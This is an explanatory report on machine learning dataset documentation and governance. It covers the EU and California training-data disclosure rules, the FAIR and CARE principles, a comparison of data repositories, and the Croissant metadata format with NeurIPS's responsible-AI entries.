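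The evidence on how well automatic scoring agrees with people is weak. Experts applied DataRubrics to 100 papers submitted to NeurIPS, and a second expert checked each result. Winata and colleagues then rechecked 100 of these annotations with the help of answers from GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, and concluded that 26% were still wrong, with a margin of error of about 9 points. The experts had often mistaken human-written labels for model-generated ones.

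This result shows that experts make many mistakes when they fill in such a form, but not that a model makes fewer. It also doesn't establish 74% agreement between people and the model, because the automatic scoring made similar errors. Reviewers who can see a model's answer may also be swayed by it.

### What TEDI adds

*TEDI* (Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues, 2025) focuses less on the quality of a dataset's labels than on how people are treated. Its 143 indicators cover matters such as consent, privacy, fairness and accountability. Each is a narrow question about the documentation, such as whether it mentions that the people in the data gave consent. The possible answers are "not applicable", "no", "yes", and "yes with evidence or justification". Documentation for the X-rays would get a "yes" if it stated that patients agreed voluntarily, and a "yes with evidence" if it reproduced the message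 they received.

Hutiri and colleagues state that a "yes" means only that the documentation includes the information. They leave it to an auditor to judge whether the patients really felt free to refuse. A "no" means that the information is missing from the documentation, which isn't evidence of wrongdoing.

The researchers, who work at Sony AI, applied the indicators by hand to 114 datasets that contain human voices, such as recorded speech and videos of people talking. Only a few documented consent, privacy or harmful content. Makers who recorded people directly or used crowd workers were more likely to mention these than those who scraped the web, but the largest datasets came from scraping. Part of the difference is unavoidable, because someone who copies a million videos has usually had no contact with the people in them and has no consent to report.

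The sample consists mainly of datasets with more than ten citations, and less-cited ones may well be worse documented. Hutiri and colleagues call the reading tedious and hope that software will eventually do it. As with DataRubrics, someone would then have to check whether the software reads as accurately as a careful person.

### The European Union's public summary

The researchers' formats are voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires some disclosure for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Their developers must publish a summary of the training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The Commission published the form on 24 July 2025, and the duty took effect on 2 August for new models. Developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027.

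The form covers every stage of training and asks for:

- the amount of text, images, audio and video, each in one of three broad ranges;
- the name of every large public dataset, with a link, where "large" means more than 3% of the public data of that type;
- whether the developer licensed data from rights holders, and of what type;
- the names of private datasets from other sources, but only if their use is publicly known;
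- the developer's own web crawlers, their behaviour, the dates of collection and the kinds of site they visited;
- the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken;
- whether the developer used its customers' data, and from which services;
- which AI models generated any synthetic data;
- what the developer did to respect refusals by rights holders and to remove illegal content.

Some of these answers reveal little. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so two models can fall in the same range even if one trained on several thousand times as much text as the other. The form doesn't cover the exact mix of sources, which the Commission treats as a trade secret. It also omits wrong labels and unsuitable uses, so it is a poor substitute for a datasheet.

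The photographer whose wedding picture ended up in CommonPool might not find their website in a developer's summary. A developer that trained on CommonPool would have to name it as a large public dataset, but wouldn't have to list the websites inside it. The list of domains covers only those the developer crawled itself or had others crawl for it, and even then a small studio's website would probably fall outside the top 10%. The Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders on request whether they used content from a particular site, but this is voluntary.

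There are few exemptions. Open-source models need a summary too, although the Act exempts them from some other duties. Small companies may list the top 5% of domains or 1,000 of them, whichever is fewer. A company that modifies someone else's model has to describe only the data it added. For models from before August 2025, a developer may leave gaps if the information no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to recover, but it must disclose and explain them.

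### What AI companies have published

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026, five months after the duty to publish them began. They found four, all from small or open developers, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and xAI had published none. In the Phi-4 document, the answer to a question about whether Microsoft had used public data was that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

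By late 2026, however, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which continues this work on its *GPAI Training Transparency* page, had listed 80 summaries and graded 64 of them. It also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary but for which it could find none, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Veo 3.1. The table shows some of the grades, from A+ to F.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
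|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

The grades come from 242 checks. One person scores each check 0, 0.5 or 1, a second person verifies the scores, and more important checks get more weight. "Transparency" covers whether the summary is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and "usefulness" covers whether readers can find and understand it.

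A low grade does not prove that a company has broken the law, because the checks also count optional fields. A company can also get a high grade without telling the public much. For example, Bria AI says that it trained its model only on licensed data. The form requires very little detail about such data, so the company could score well with a short summary. The graders also have no access to the training data, so they can't tell whether a well-written summary is true.

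The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The AI Accountability Lab says that the Office is investigating compliance with the duty to publish summaries. The Office will check whether developers have filled in the form properly, but not whether a particular book or picture was in the data.

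### California's AB 2013

California's law has been in force since 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, describes its twelve topics. Developers have to say where their datasets came from or who owns them, what purpose the data serves, what types of data it includes and how many data points there are, for which a range is enough. They also have to state:

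- whether they bought or licensed the data;
- whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information;
- whether they cleaned or processed it, and why;
- when they collected it and first used it;
- whether they used synthetic data.

The law exempts systems used solely for security or for operating aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies. It does not exempt small companies or open models. It sets no penalty, so the state would probably have to sue under the state's unfair competition law.

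Developers can comply with the law in very general terms. OpenAI covers its systems together in one disclosure, names broad sources such as public material, data from partners, information from users and synthetic data, and says that collection began around 2018. xAI also lists broad groups. An illustrator who wants to know whether xAI trained Grok on a particular drawing may learn of a source and a period to look into, but the law doesn't require a searchable list of works.

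xAI is nevertheless challenging the law. It argues that California is forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect. California replies that the summaries are factual product information and that xAI has not identified a single trade secret it would have to reveal. A federal judge refused to block the law in March 2026, and an appeals court heard the case on 18 November. By 28 November it had not ruled, and the duty to publish remained in effect.

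### Who pays for documentation, and who reads it?

Documenting a dataset mostly benefits people other than its makers, who do the work and take the risk. A datasheet takes time to write, and it may reveal the makers' trade secrets or expose them to legal claims. It helps users avoid unsuitable data, and it gives people whose photographs or words are in the dataset a better chance of finding out. The makers spend less time answering the same questions by email, may notice a problem before it becomes expensive, and can gain a reputation for openness. But these rewards are small in a field that gives little credit for work on data.

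The European grades suggest that cost is not the main reason large companies write poor summaries. Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative have far less money than OpenAI or Google and wrote much better ones. They also set out to be open about their data, so they have less to lose from a full account. A company with valuable secrets and copyright lawsuits to worry about may be safer being vague, unless the AI Office penalises vague summaries.

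There is little hard evidence that people read dataset documentation. Winata and colleagues say that users seldom consult datasheets, but they give no figures. Gebru and colleagues report that academic researchers had published datasheets and that Microsoft, Google and IBM were trying them out internally, which shows that people were willing to write them. The European summaries are hard even to find. Blankvoort and colleagues tried search engines, AI chatbots, legal pages, technical reports and the sites that host the models, and still worried that they had missed some. They recommend that the AI Office put all the summaries on one site.

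## What do the FAIR principles require, and which repositories meet them?

Documentation is of little use if its web page has disappeared or the dataset has changed since it was written. The FAIR principles are fifteen guidelines meant to keep data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable, by software as well as people. A dataset can follow all fifteen and still be biased or wrong. Harvard Dataverse and Zenodo handle most of the guidelines on finding and access automatically, while Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML leave more to the uploader. No repository can supply everything the guidelines require, because only a dataset's makers know where the data came from.

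### Where the principles came from

In 2014, researchers, publishers, funders and companies met in Leiden, the Netherlands, to discuss why scientists found it so hard to reuse one another's data. A working group refined the meeting's draft, and Wilkinson, Dumontier and colleagues (2016) published the result in *The FAIR Guiding Principles for scientific data management and stewardship*.

Wilkinson and colleagues describe a biologist who wants to compare gene measurements from a disease-causing organism with other people's. No specialised archive exists for such data, so the biologist has to guess where others might have put theirs, whether those sites can search by species or tissue, whether the formats match and what the owners allow. Gathering the data for a question like this often takes specialists weeks or months. Wilkinson and colleagues think the technology was already good enough,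 and that scientists took too little care when they published their data.

The FAIR principles differed from similar proposals in their emphasis on making data usable by software. A person can often tell from the layout of a web page what a dataset contains, but can't read thousands of such pages. Ideally, a program given an unfamiliar dataset should be able to determine what it is, whether it suits the task and whether the licence and consent allow its use, and then act accordingly. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that programs may rarely be able to do all of this.

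The principles are not a standard and do not prescribe any technology, so there is no official test of whether a dataset is FAIR. A publisher can adopt a few at a time, which makes it easy to start.

### The fifteen guidelines

Findable data have a globally unique and persistent identifier (F1), such as a DOI, which journals also use for articles. The data come with rich metadata (F2), which include the data's identifier (F3) and appear in a searchable index (F4). The identifier matters because descriptions and files often get separated, and without it nobody can be sure which description belongs to which file.

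To be accessible, data must be retrievable by their identifier over a standard protocol, such as HTTPS, which web pages use (A1). The protocol must be open and free (A1.1) and allow for logins where necessary (A1.2), so accessible data need not be open to everyone. The metadata should also remain available after the data are gone (A2). Publishers easily overlook this because deleting a dataset usually means deleting its page too. The licence of MS-Celeb-1M disappeared this way when Microsoft withdrew the data.

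For data to be interoperable, the makers must express them in a formal, shared language that software can interpret (I1), use vocabularies that are themselves FAIR (I2), and link to related data in a way that states the relationship, such as "translation of" (I3). Without a shared vocabulary, two datasets can use the same label for different things. In Britain a robin is *Erithacus rubecula*, but in the United States it is *Turdus migratorius*, a much larger thrush. A model trained on British and American collections merged by the label "robin" would learn to treat the two species as one. Using Latin names from a published list in both collections would prevent this.

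Reusable data have many accurate and relevant attributes (R1), a clear licence (R1.1), detailed provenance (R1.2) and a form that meets the standards of their field (R1.3). People often neglect the licence and the provenance because a file opens without them. Leaving them out causes problems later, for instance when a company wants to use the data in a product, or when someone suspects that a test set shares photographs with a training set.

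### A dataset on a laboratory web page

Suppose the bird team puts its 10,000 photographs in a file called `birds_final.zip` on its laboratory's website. A spreadsheet in the file gives each photograph a species code, such as "R" for robin. The page has the description "Ten garden species, free for research" and a student's email address. Later the team deposits the same collection in a repository. The table shows how well the dataset meets each letter of FAIR before and after the move.

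| Letter | On the laboratory's page | After the deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Findable | A web address that stops working if the page moves; no entry in a catalogue | A DOI and a searchable entry with title, makers and keywords |
| Accessible | Anyone can download it until the laboratory deletes the page and the description with it | The same download, and a description that outlives the photographs |
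| Interoperable | Unexplained species codes | Latin names, if the team adds them |
| Reusable | "Free for research"; no record of who took or labelled the photographs | A named licence and an account of the methods, if the team provides them |

The first two rows improve as soon as the team uploads its data, provided the repository keeps descriptions of deleted data. The last two improve only if the team also replaces the codes, looks up when and where it took its photographs, and finds out who labelled them. The team can't license the photographs that came from the web, so it may have to leave them out or list their original addresses and terms. A form with a compulsory licence field would accept "CC BY 4.0" for the whole collection, and the entry would look complete even though the licence was wrong for the web photographs.

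### Link rot and silent changes

Links stop working when someone reorganises a website, closes a project or lets a domain name expire. A DOI protects against some of this link rot by sending the reader through a central service that looks up the current address of the dataset's page. TIB's *Digital Object Identifier (DOI)* explains that the institution that registered the DOI commits itself to supplying the new address if the page moves. The DOI therefore keeps working after a move only if the institution does this. According to *DOI Persistence* by DataCite, which registers DOIs for data, nobody can delete a DOI. But the files behind it can still disappear, in which case the DOI should lead to a page that describes what used to be there.

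A DOI does little to preserve a dataset that is only a list of web addresses, such as LAION-5B or CommonPool, because the list may remain available while the images it points to disappear. Two teams that download the dataset a year apart may then train on different images.

A file can also change while its address stays the same. Suppose the bird team corrects 50 labels in its 1,000-photograph test set and uploads the new file under the old name. A model had 800 answers right by the old labels. The corrections change 30 of its answers from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong, so its score is now 800 + 30 − 5 = 825. One paper reports 80% and a later one 82.5% for the same model on what appears to be the same test, and readers may mistake the difference for progress.

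Version numbers solve this if papers cite them and the old files remain available. A checksum, or fingerprint of a file, also shows that the file has changed, but it can't restore the old one. Some repositories mark versions by adding ".v2" to the DOI. People understand this, but the University of Münster's *DOI versioning* points out that software can't tell from the suffix that two DOIs belong to versions of one dataset. Linking the two DOIs in the metadata would let software identify the relationship.

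### Five repositories compared

The table compares five places where researchers share machine learning data. The size limits come from the hosting guidelines of NeurIPS (2026) and, for Zenodo, from OpenAIRE's *Zenodo*.

| Repository | Identifier | Versions | Access | Size limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard Dataverse | DOI or similar for every published dataset | Numbered | Open or restricted | 1 TB per dataset, 2.5 GB per file |
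| Zenodo | DOI for every published record | A DOI for each version and one for all | Open or restricted | 50 GB and 100 files per record |
| Hugging Face | DOI on request | Full history of file changes | Public, private or gated | 300 GB per public dataset |
| Kaggle | DOI on request | Numbered | Public or private | 200 GB per dataset |
| OpenML | Its own dataset number | Numbered | Mostly public | 200 GB per dataset |

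Harvard Dataverse's basic design comes closest to the FAIR principles. Wilkinson and colleagues, who used it as an example in 2016, note that it keeps the metadata public even if the data are restricted or removed for privacy reasons, as principle A2 requires. Programs can search it and download files, using a token where access is restricted.

Zenodo, hosted at the physics laboratory CERN, is the strictest about changes. Depositors cannot alter the files of a published record, although they can ask for a correction within the first week, according to a guide by UBC Brain Circuits at the University of British Columbia. Later changes require a new version with its own DOI. This suits a finished test set but would be inconvenient for a collection that changes daily. Zenodo's size limit rules out many training sets, though it may grant a one-time quota of 100 GB on request.

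Hugging Face records the history of dataset files, so a user can name the exact revision that an experiment used. A user who gives only the dataset's name normally gets the latest files. Hugging Face's newer Storage Buckets, meant for large working files, do not keep this history, according to its *Hub documentation*. Owners can "gate" a dataset, requiring users to request access or accept conditions first.

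A DOI on Hugging Face is less useful than one on Zenodo. Hugging Face's *Digital Object Identifier (DOI)* says that owners can generate a DOI with a button, and a new one when the data change. Once a dataset has a DOI, its owners must ask support staff before deleting, renaming or hiding it. But in *DOI Metadata and Findability*, a post on the company's forum, a user from the Imageomics Institute describes a beetle dataset whose two DOIs, generated for different revisions, both led to the current files. Outsiders apparently couldn't see which revision belonged to which DOI. This is only one user's report, and the company may have since fixed the problem, but a reader who wants the exact data behind a paper should check the revision as well as the DOI.

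OpenML has weaker identifiers but describes the data better, recording the number of rows and columns, missing values and which column a model should predict. General archives rarely collect such details, because they also accept interview transcripts and telescope images. A researcher might sensibly deposit a finished dataset in Zenodo for citation and put a copy on OpenML or Hugging Face for daily use, linking the two entries.

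Preservation commitments are harder to compare. Zenodo keeps its files in the CERN data centre, alongside data from the Large Hadron Collider. The Imageomics Institute's *Data Archive Publication Options Comparative Overview* lists duplicates and nightly tape backups for Zenodo, but three question marks for Hugging Face. Researchers looked for a commitment and did not find one, though Hugging Face may still have backups. According to Hugging Face's *Storage limits*, the company offers free space for public data and charges for private storage above a free allowance. It could change these terms, and Google could change Kaggle's.

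FAIR recommends that archives let software access their data, but a public archive also has to pay for the computers that handle those requests. In 2026 the blog post *Zenodo performance* described a period of high load, during which staff were adjusting request limits and trying to reduce excessive automated traffic.

### How complete are the descriptions on Hugging Face?

A repository can offer a field for every FAIR attribute and still have most of the fields left blank. Wilson and colleagues collected metadata from 554,300 Hugging Face datasets on 1 December 2025, nearly all of those on the site at the time. Every dataset had an identifier and a creation date, which the site generates itself. The type of data, such as text or images, was available for 78.3%, but only 12.9% had a task label, such as translation, and 10.2% a language label. Uploaders supply most of the labels for type,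 task and language.

Only 10.2% of the datasets have a language filled in, so someone who filters the site for Swahili text will miss any Swahili dataset whose owner left the field blank. The real gap is smaller than that figure implies, because some datasets, such as sets of X-rays, have no language to record. Many of the datasets may also be experiments that nobody else was meant to use. The most popular 1% account for 87.3% of all downloads, and the study doesn't report how well those datasets are documented. If their documentation is better than average, a typical download comes with better metadata than the average dataset has.

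Even a completed language field may not show where the text comes from. "Spanish" may refer to text from Madrid, Lima or both, and a model that does well on one may do worse on the other. *AtlasNLP* (Nwatu, Amare and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to extract details of 13,462 datasets from language-processing papers. It found explicit evidence of the country represented for 18.2% of the datasets, and for 26.0% when it included indirect clues such as a regional dialect. English was among the languages of 70.7% of the datasets with no country identified, compared with 49.9% of those with an explicit one. The extraction may have missed some countries, but it drew on the full papers, so readers would probably learn even less from a repository's short entry.

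### What FAIR does not promise

Access to FAIR data can be restricted. Wilkinson and colleagues note that sensitive personal data can be largely FAIR if a public description explains what they contain and how to apply for access. Size can be another reason to keep data in one place. At the Cornell High Energy Synchrotron Source, an X-ray laboratory, raw datasets can reach 100 TB, while their metadata take up less than 1 MB. *FOXDEN* (Kuznetsov, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that publishes the metadata with a DOI, a licence and instructions for requesting the data, which stay at the laboratory. The original researchers decide who may have the data. The system also records the source dataset and software used to make each new dataset, so outsiders can trace how it was made without having the files.

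FAIR data can also be biased or wrong. Full metadata will help users notice that the bird team's photographs include few young birds, but it won't correct the imbalance. A test set can have a DOI, a licence and a complete history even if 6% of its labels are wrong. None of the fifteen guidelines requires anyone to check labels, although R1 does require accurate attributes.

The principles also leave out much of what keeps an archive running. *Crosswalks among stewardship maturity assessment approaches promoting trustworthy FAIR data and repositories* points out that the four FAIR qualities are only a subset of what two older schemes cover, one for assessing repositories and one for assessing how well people look after a dataset. An archive could therefore have excellent metadata but no plan for when its funding ends.

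### The CARE principles

FAIR aims to make data useful to people who want to use them, while the CARE principles, which Carroll and colleagues published in 2020, concern the people the data describe, in particular Indigenous peoples. The letters stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Communities should benefit from the use of their data and have a say in how others use them. Those who work with the data should be able to show how they support the community, and should put its rights and wellbeing first at every stage.

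Suppose a university has old recordings of songs in a language with few speakers, and deposits them with a DOI, a detailed description and a licence that lets anyone reuse them. The recordings may be fully FAIR even though nobody has asked the community, which may regard some songs as unsuitable for outsiders. The community may also get nothing if a company trains a speech model on the recordings. Under CARE, the community would help decide what to publish and on what terms, and might ask for a speech tool in its own language in return. It needs to have this say before publication, because a Creative Commons licence can't be revoked for people who already have the recordings.

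FAIR and CARE are compatible in theory, because FAIR allows restricted access and the community could decide who gets it. In practice they conflict whenever funders or journals reward the widest possible reuse. CARE is also harder to check, because software can confirm that an entry names a community contact but not that the community was free to refuse.

### The AI-FAIR checklist

*From FAIR to AI-FAIR* (Campolongo, Sokol and colleagues, November 2026) proposes an extension of FAIR for machine learning in ecology. It argues that a dataset can meet the original principles and still need a lot of human work to determine whether it suits a particular scientific question. It divides the necessary metadata into four kinds, which the table illustrates with the bird photographs.

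| Kind of metadata | Example for the bird photographs |
|---|---|
| Structural | File formats, and what each column of the spreadsheet means |
| Scientific | How long the cameras ran, and which list of species names the team followed |
| Provenance | Original sources, checksums and the software that cropped the pictures |
| Governance | The licence, permission to photograph and restrictions on rare species |

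The scientific metadata go furthest beyond what a typical repository collects. If there are no photographs of wrens from June, the wrens may have been absent or the cameras may have been off. Anyone modelling bird numbers needs to know which, and the file format and licence don't show that. Governance includes the CARE principles and draws on a 2025 practice from the engineering body IEEE on the provenance of Indigenous peoples' data.

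Campolongo and colleagues also want improvements to a dataset to reach the archive it came from. If a research group corrects the species names in a downloaded copy, those corrections usually stay with that group, and the next group repeats the work. Good provenance would let the original archive find the corrections, check them and publish a new version that credits the people who made them.

The checklist comes with an evaluation program in which an AI agent finds the available metadata, rates each item as "meets", "partial", "does not meet" or "not applicable", and gives its evidence. A fixed script then turns the ratings into four scores. The first uses structural metadata to assess whether a dataset is ready for machine learning, and the second adds scientific metadata to assess whether it is ready for a given task. The other two cover traceability and ethical care. The checklist is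 still under public review, and two data providers, the National Ecological Observatory Network and NatureServe, have begun trying out the program. The paper doesn't report how often the agent's ratings match an expert's, so the scores are best treated as a list of things to look into.

### The GlueX experiment

Even data managed carefully by professionals can fall far short of FAIR. In *Toward FAIR and AI-Ready Data*, Panta, Sawatzky and colleagues (2026) assessed data from GlueX, a nuclear physics experiment at Jefferson Lab in Virginia, against all fifteen guidelines by inspecting databases and code and talking to the physicists and computing staff. The data fully met none of the guidelines, partly met five and failed ten.

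The experiment keeps plenty of metadata. One database automatically records the conditions of every detector run, such as the beam energy. Another holds the calibration constants and never overwrites an old value. But neither identifies the data files it describes. The run number is unique only within one experimental hall, and a file's path on the laboratory's computers serves as its catalogue entry. A person or program therefore has to know the naming scheme to find the right file, and also needs a laboratory account.

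Panta and colleagues faulted the experiment because access depended on knowing file paths, without a standard procedure that an outsider could follow. They did not count the restriction to members as a fault in itself. They rated the experiment "partial" on A2 because its databases would survive the loss of the data files but could not show exactly which files had been lost. The experiment also got partial credit for provenance. It stores its reconstruction software in containers, which preserve the whole software environment, but details of later analyses are scattered across code and internal wiki pages.

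Some fixes are under way. A prototype gives each new file an identifier and a link to its run as the detector's computers write the file. The laboratory is also extending a suitable catalogue from another physics programme to GlueX. Panta and colleagues think it would be most valuable to record how precisely the detector measures things, because much of that information exists only in experts' heads, in published papers or in simulation code. No FAIR guideline mentions measurement uncertainty by name, but a model trained without it may treat a rough measurement as an exact one. A set of uncertainty tables has been proposed but not yet built.

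All five researchers work at Jefferson Lab, which gave them access to systems that outsiders can't see. No independent team has repeated the assessment, but the low marks at least don't suggest that the researchers were trying to make their lab look good.

### Why automatic FAIR scores disagree

Two programs that make such assessments can give the same dataset very different scores. One reason is that some programs check only that a field exists, while others check what it contains. Panta and colleagues read the source code of AIDRIN, a program for inspecting scientific data, and found that its metadata check only looks for the names of expected fields in a file that the user supplies. The check doesn't test whether the identifier works or the licence is valid. The bird team could enter "ask the student" as its licence and pass. A stricter program would fail the same entry, although both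 results would be presented as metadata scores.

Scores also depend on how a program counts partial compliance. GlueX partly met five of fifteen guidelines and fully met none. Its score is 17% if each partly met guideline earns half a point, 0% if only full compliance counts, and 33% if partial compliance earns a full point. Panta and colleagues published a verdict for each guideline but no total score.

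Items that don't apply cause a similar problem. If a dataset meets six of ten items, it scores 60%. If an assessor decides that two of the four unmet items are irrelevant, such as questions about Indigenous data for a set of computer-generated shapes, the score rises to six out of eight, or 75%. The AI-FAIR program leaves out such items, which is reasonable as long as the agent judges their relevance correctly. The fixed script guarantees the same score only if the ratings are the same, and an agent may rate the dataset differently if it finds an extra web page on its second attempt.

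Programs that examine the data as well as the metadata are built on assumptions from the field they were first made for. Panta and colleagues assessed AIDRIN and two widely used data-checking packages, deepchecks and Great Expectations, against 26 criteria for data that AI can use. Together the three covered 10 of the criteria well, and none covered more than five alone. By default, deepchecks fails a dataset if the rarest class is less than a tenth the size of the largest. That may be a useful warning for a shop's customer records, but physicists often study events that are far rarer.

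Listing each result with its evidence is therefore more useful than giving a total. Someone choosing a dataset for a commercial product can check the licence and ignore a missing keyword, and someone reproducing an experiment can check the version and provenance.

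## How does the Croissant metadata format work?

Croissant is a format for describing a machine learning dataset in one text file. The file lists the data files, describes how their contents are structured and identifies the part that holds the labels. A program can use this file to load the dataset without code written specially for that dataset. By February 2026, more than 700,000 datasets had a Croissant file. Websites generate most of these files automatically and leave out the dataset's origin, biases and limits, which people have to write down.

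### Why each dataset needs its own loading code

Suppose a researcher wants to combine three collections of bird photographs. One has a folder for each species, another lists the species in a spreadsheet, and the third puts a code in each file name, such as `R_0412.jpg`. The researcher has to write three loading programs, and a mistake in one of them could mislabel thousands of photographs.

General formats for describing datasets already existed, such as schema.org, a shared set of terms for marking up web pages. According to Google Research's *Croissant*, the post that introduced the format, these formats mainly help people find data. They don't specify how to combine a folder of images with a table, or which examples are for testing.

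MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, published Croissant in March 2024 as an extension of schema.org. The data files themselves stay as they are. Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues (2024), in *Croissant*, divide the format into four layers:

- **Description:** the dataset's name, licence, creators and similar facts, mostly in schema.org's terms.
- **Resources:** the files. A FileObject is a single file, with its address and format. A FileSet is a group of similar files, such as everything in an archive whose name ends in `.jpg`.
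- **Structure:** the contents of the files. A RecordSet is a set of records of the same kind, such as the rows of a table. A Field is one piece of information in each record, such as a column, along with the place its values come from.
- **Machine learning meaning:** for example, which Field holds the label and which records belong to the test set.

The last layer also resolves ambiguities that would otherwise cause silent errors. Many image datasets mark an object with a box described by four numbers, which may be the positions of two opposite corners or the box's centre, width and height. A program that reads them the wrong way will still run, but it will train the model on the wrong part of every picture.

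### From a table of birds to a loaded dataset

Suppose the bird team publishes an archive of pictures, `photos.zip`, and a table, `labels.csv`, with two columns. The `file` column contains names such as `0001.jpg`, and the `species` column contains labels such as *Erithacus rubecula*. The excerpt below, with its checksum shortened, describes the table as a FileObject and the `species` column as a Field.

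```json
{
  "@type": "cr:FileObject",
  "@id": "labels.csv",
  "contentUrl": "labels.csv",
  "encodingFormat": "text/csv",
  "sha256": "5d1f...c07a"
},

{
  "@type": "cr:Field",
  "@id": "birds/species",
  "dataType": ["sc:Text", "cr:Label"],
  "source": {
    "fileObject": { "@id": "labels.csv" },
    "extract": { "column": "species" }
  }
}
```

Other parts of the file refer to an item by its `@id`. `cr:Label` marks the species as the answer a model should predict. The full file would also describe the archive, a FileSet for the pictures inside it, and Fields for the file name and the picture. A reference between the file names in the archive and the `file` column lets a program pair each picture with its species.

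A program could then use the dataset in three steps:

1. **Find it.** The team embeds the Croissant text in the dataset's web page, where search engines can read it. Google Dataset Search has a filter that shows only datasets with Croissant metadata.
2. **Check it.** The program confirms that the required entries are there, downloads `labels.csv`, computes its checksum and compares the result with the recorded one. If the team has changed the table without updating the checksum, the two differ and the program can stop with an error.
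3. **Load it.** The program opens the archive and returns one record at a time, each with a picture, its file name and its species. Common machine learning tools such as TensorFlow and PyTorch can use these records directly. If the file also defines training and test sets, a user can request just one of them.

The second step works only if the team recorded a checksum. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) strongly recommends checksums for datasets with version numbers, but checksums and version numbers are both optional. It advises against checksums for files that are still changing. A collection of share prices, for example, would have checksums for past years but none for the current one. Researchers who load it at different times have to stop at the same date to get the same data.

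### Responsible AI fields and provenance

MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024) defines 20 RAI ("Responsible AI") fields, which cover much of what a datasheet does. They include fields for how the makers collected and cleaned the data, who labelled it, how many people labelled each item, whether it contains sensitive information, and its biases, limitations and recommended uses.

Most of these fields accept any text, so software can find the paragraph on annotators in each of a thousand datasets but can't easily identify which datasets had expert annotators. A few fields are stricter, such as the type of collection, which has recommended values like "Surveys" and "Web Scraping". But in the specification's own example, a set of satellite images of burnt land, this field contains the number and size of the images.

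The 2024 specification left tracing a dataset's history largely to later releases. Version 1.1 of the main format, from January 2026, handles it with PROV-O, an existing vocabulary for provenance. PROV-O links data to the activities that produced it, such as labelling, and to the people or software responsible. The links can apply at several levels:

- A whole dataset can point to its source. ImageNet-C, a deliberately degraded version of ImageNet, would point to ImageNet.
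- A file can name the web crawl it came from.
- A column of labels can name the program that generated it.
- A single label can name the person who chose it, with details such as age and gender.

Links between datasets would help when data is withdrawn. If every derivative of DukeMTMC had linked to the original, software could have listed the derivatives when Duke's video was withdrawn from use. Links from labels to annotators would let a researcher check whether one person made most of the mistakes, though publishing annotators' age and gender could also make them identifiable.

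Version 1.1 can also express conditions of use in standard codes, for example that people may use a set of medical images only for non-commercial research. The specification leaves it to whoever reads the file to interpret codes from outside vocabularies, and a program that ignores them can still load the data. MLCommons (2026) therefore overstates what Croissant does when it calls the format "an active enforcer of data governance" in its announcement. The codes can also be wrong. In one of the specification's examples, the text describes permission for general research, but the code below it permits health, medical or biomedical use.

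### The eight entries NeurIPS requires

Since 2026, NeurIPS has required eight RAI and provenance entries for new datasets. In *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, the track's chairs, Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), hope the entries will reduce misuse and misleading conclusions. The table summarises the entries in the NeurIPS hosting guidelines, with invented answers for the bird photographs.

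| Entry | What the makers should state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limitations | Gaps, quality problems and uses to avoid | Ten garden species; unsuitable for estimating bird numbers |
| Biases | What is over- or under-represented, and the likely effect | Mostly early spring, so models may fail on young birds |
| Personal or sensitive information | Any that is present, such as location, age or health | Some files contain the coordinates of private gardens |
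| Use cases | What the data measures, the evidence for this, and untested uses | Naming the species in a clear photograph; untested on video |
| Social impact | Possible benefits and harms, and any precautions | Helps volunteers record birds; the team removed pictures of nests |
| Synthetic data | Whether there is any | No |
| Source datasets | Links to the datasets it comes from | None; the web photographs came from separate pages |
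| Provenance activities | How the makers collected, cleaned and labelled the data, and who did it | Two volunteers labelled each photograph, and a third settled disagreements |

Five of the eight come from the original 20 RAI fields. The synthetic data flag is newer, and the last two rows use PROV-O.

NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, an online form for filling in the entries, includes guidance on giving specific answers. Under biases, dataset makers should state, for example, that most annotators came from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada and had been to university, rather than write that "the dataset may contain demographic bias". If a dataset contains no personal information, its makers should say so, so that readers know they considered the question. If crowd workers labelled the data, the makers should report how they chose and paid those workers.

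The entry on use cases is the most demanding because it requires evidence of construct validity, such as expert checks of the answers or a comparison with human performance. Only about half of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed included any such evidence, so many benchmark makers would have to do new work to complete the entry properly.

### What the adoption figures hide

MLCommons counted 700,000 datasets with Croissant metadata in February 2026, up from the 400,000 that Akhtar and colleagues reported in 2024. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit that helped write version 1.1, reports over 800,000 on Hugging Face alone, which is hard to reconcile with other counts. Wilson and colleagues found 554,300 datasets there in December 2025, and *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the site was gaining a little over 32,000 a month that year.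 At that rate, it would have had roughly 620,000 by February. The Open Data Institute's figure may include private datasets.

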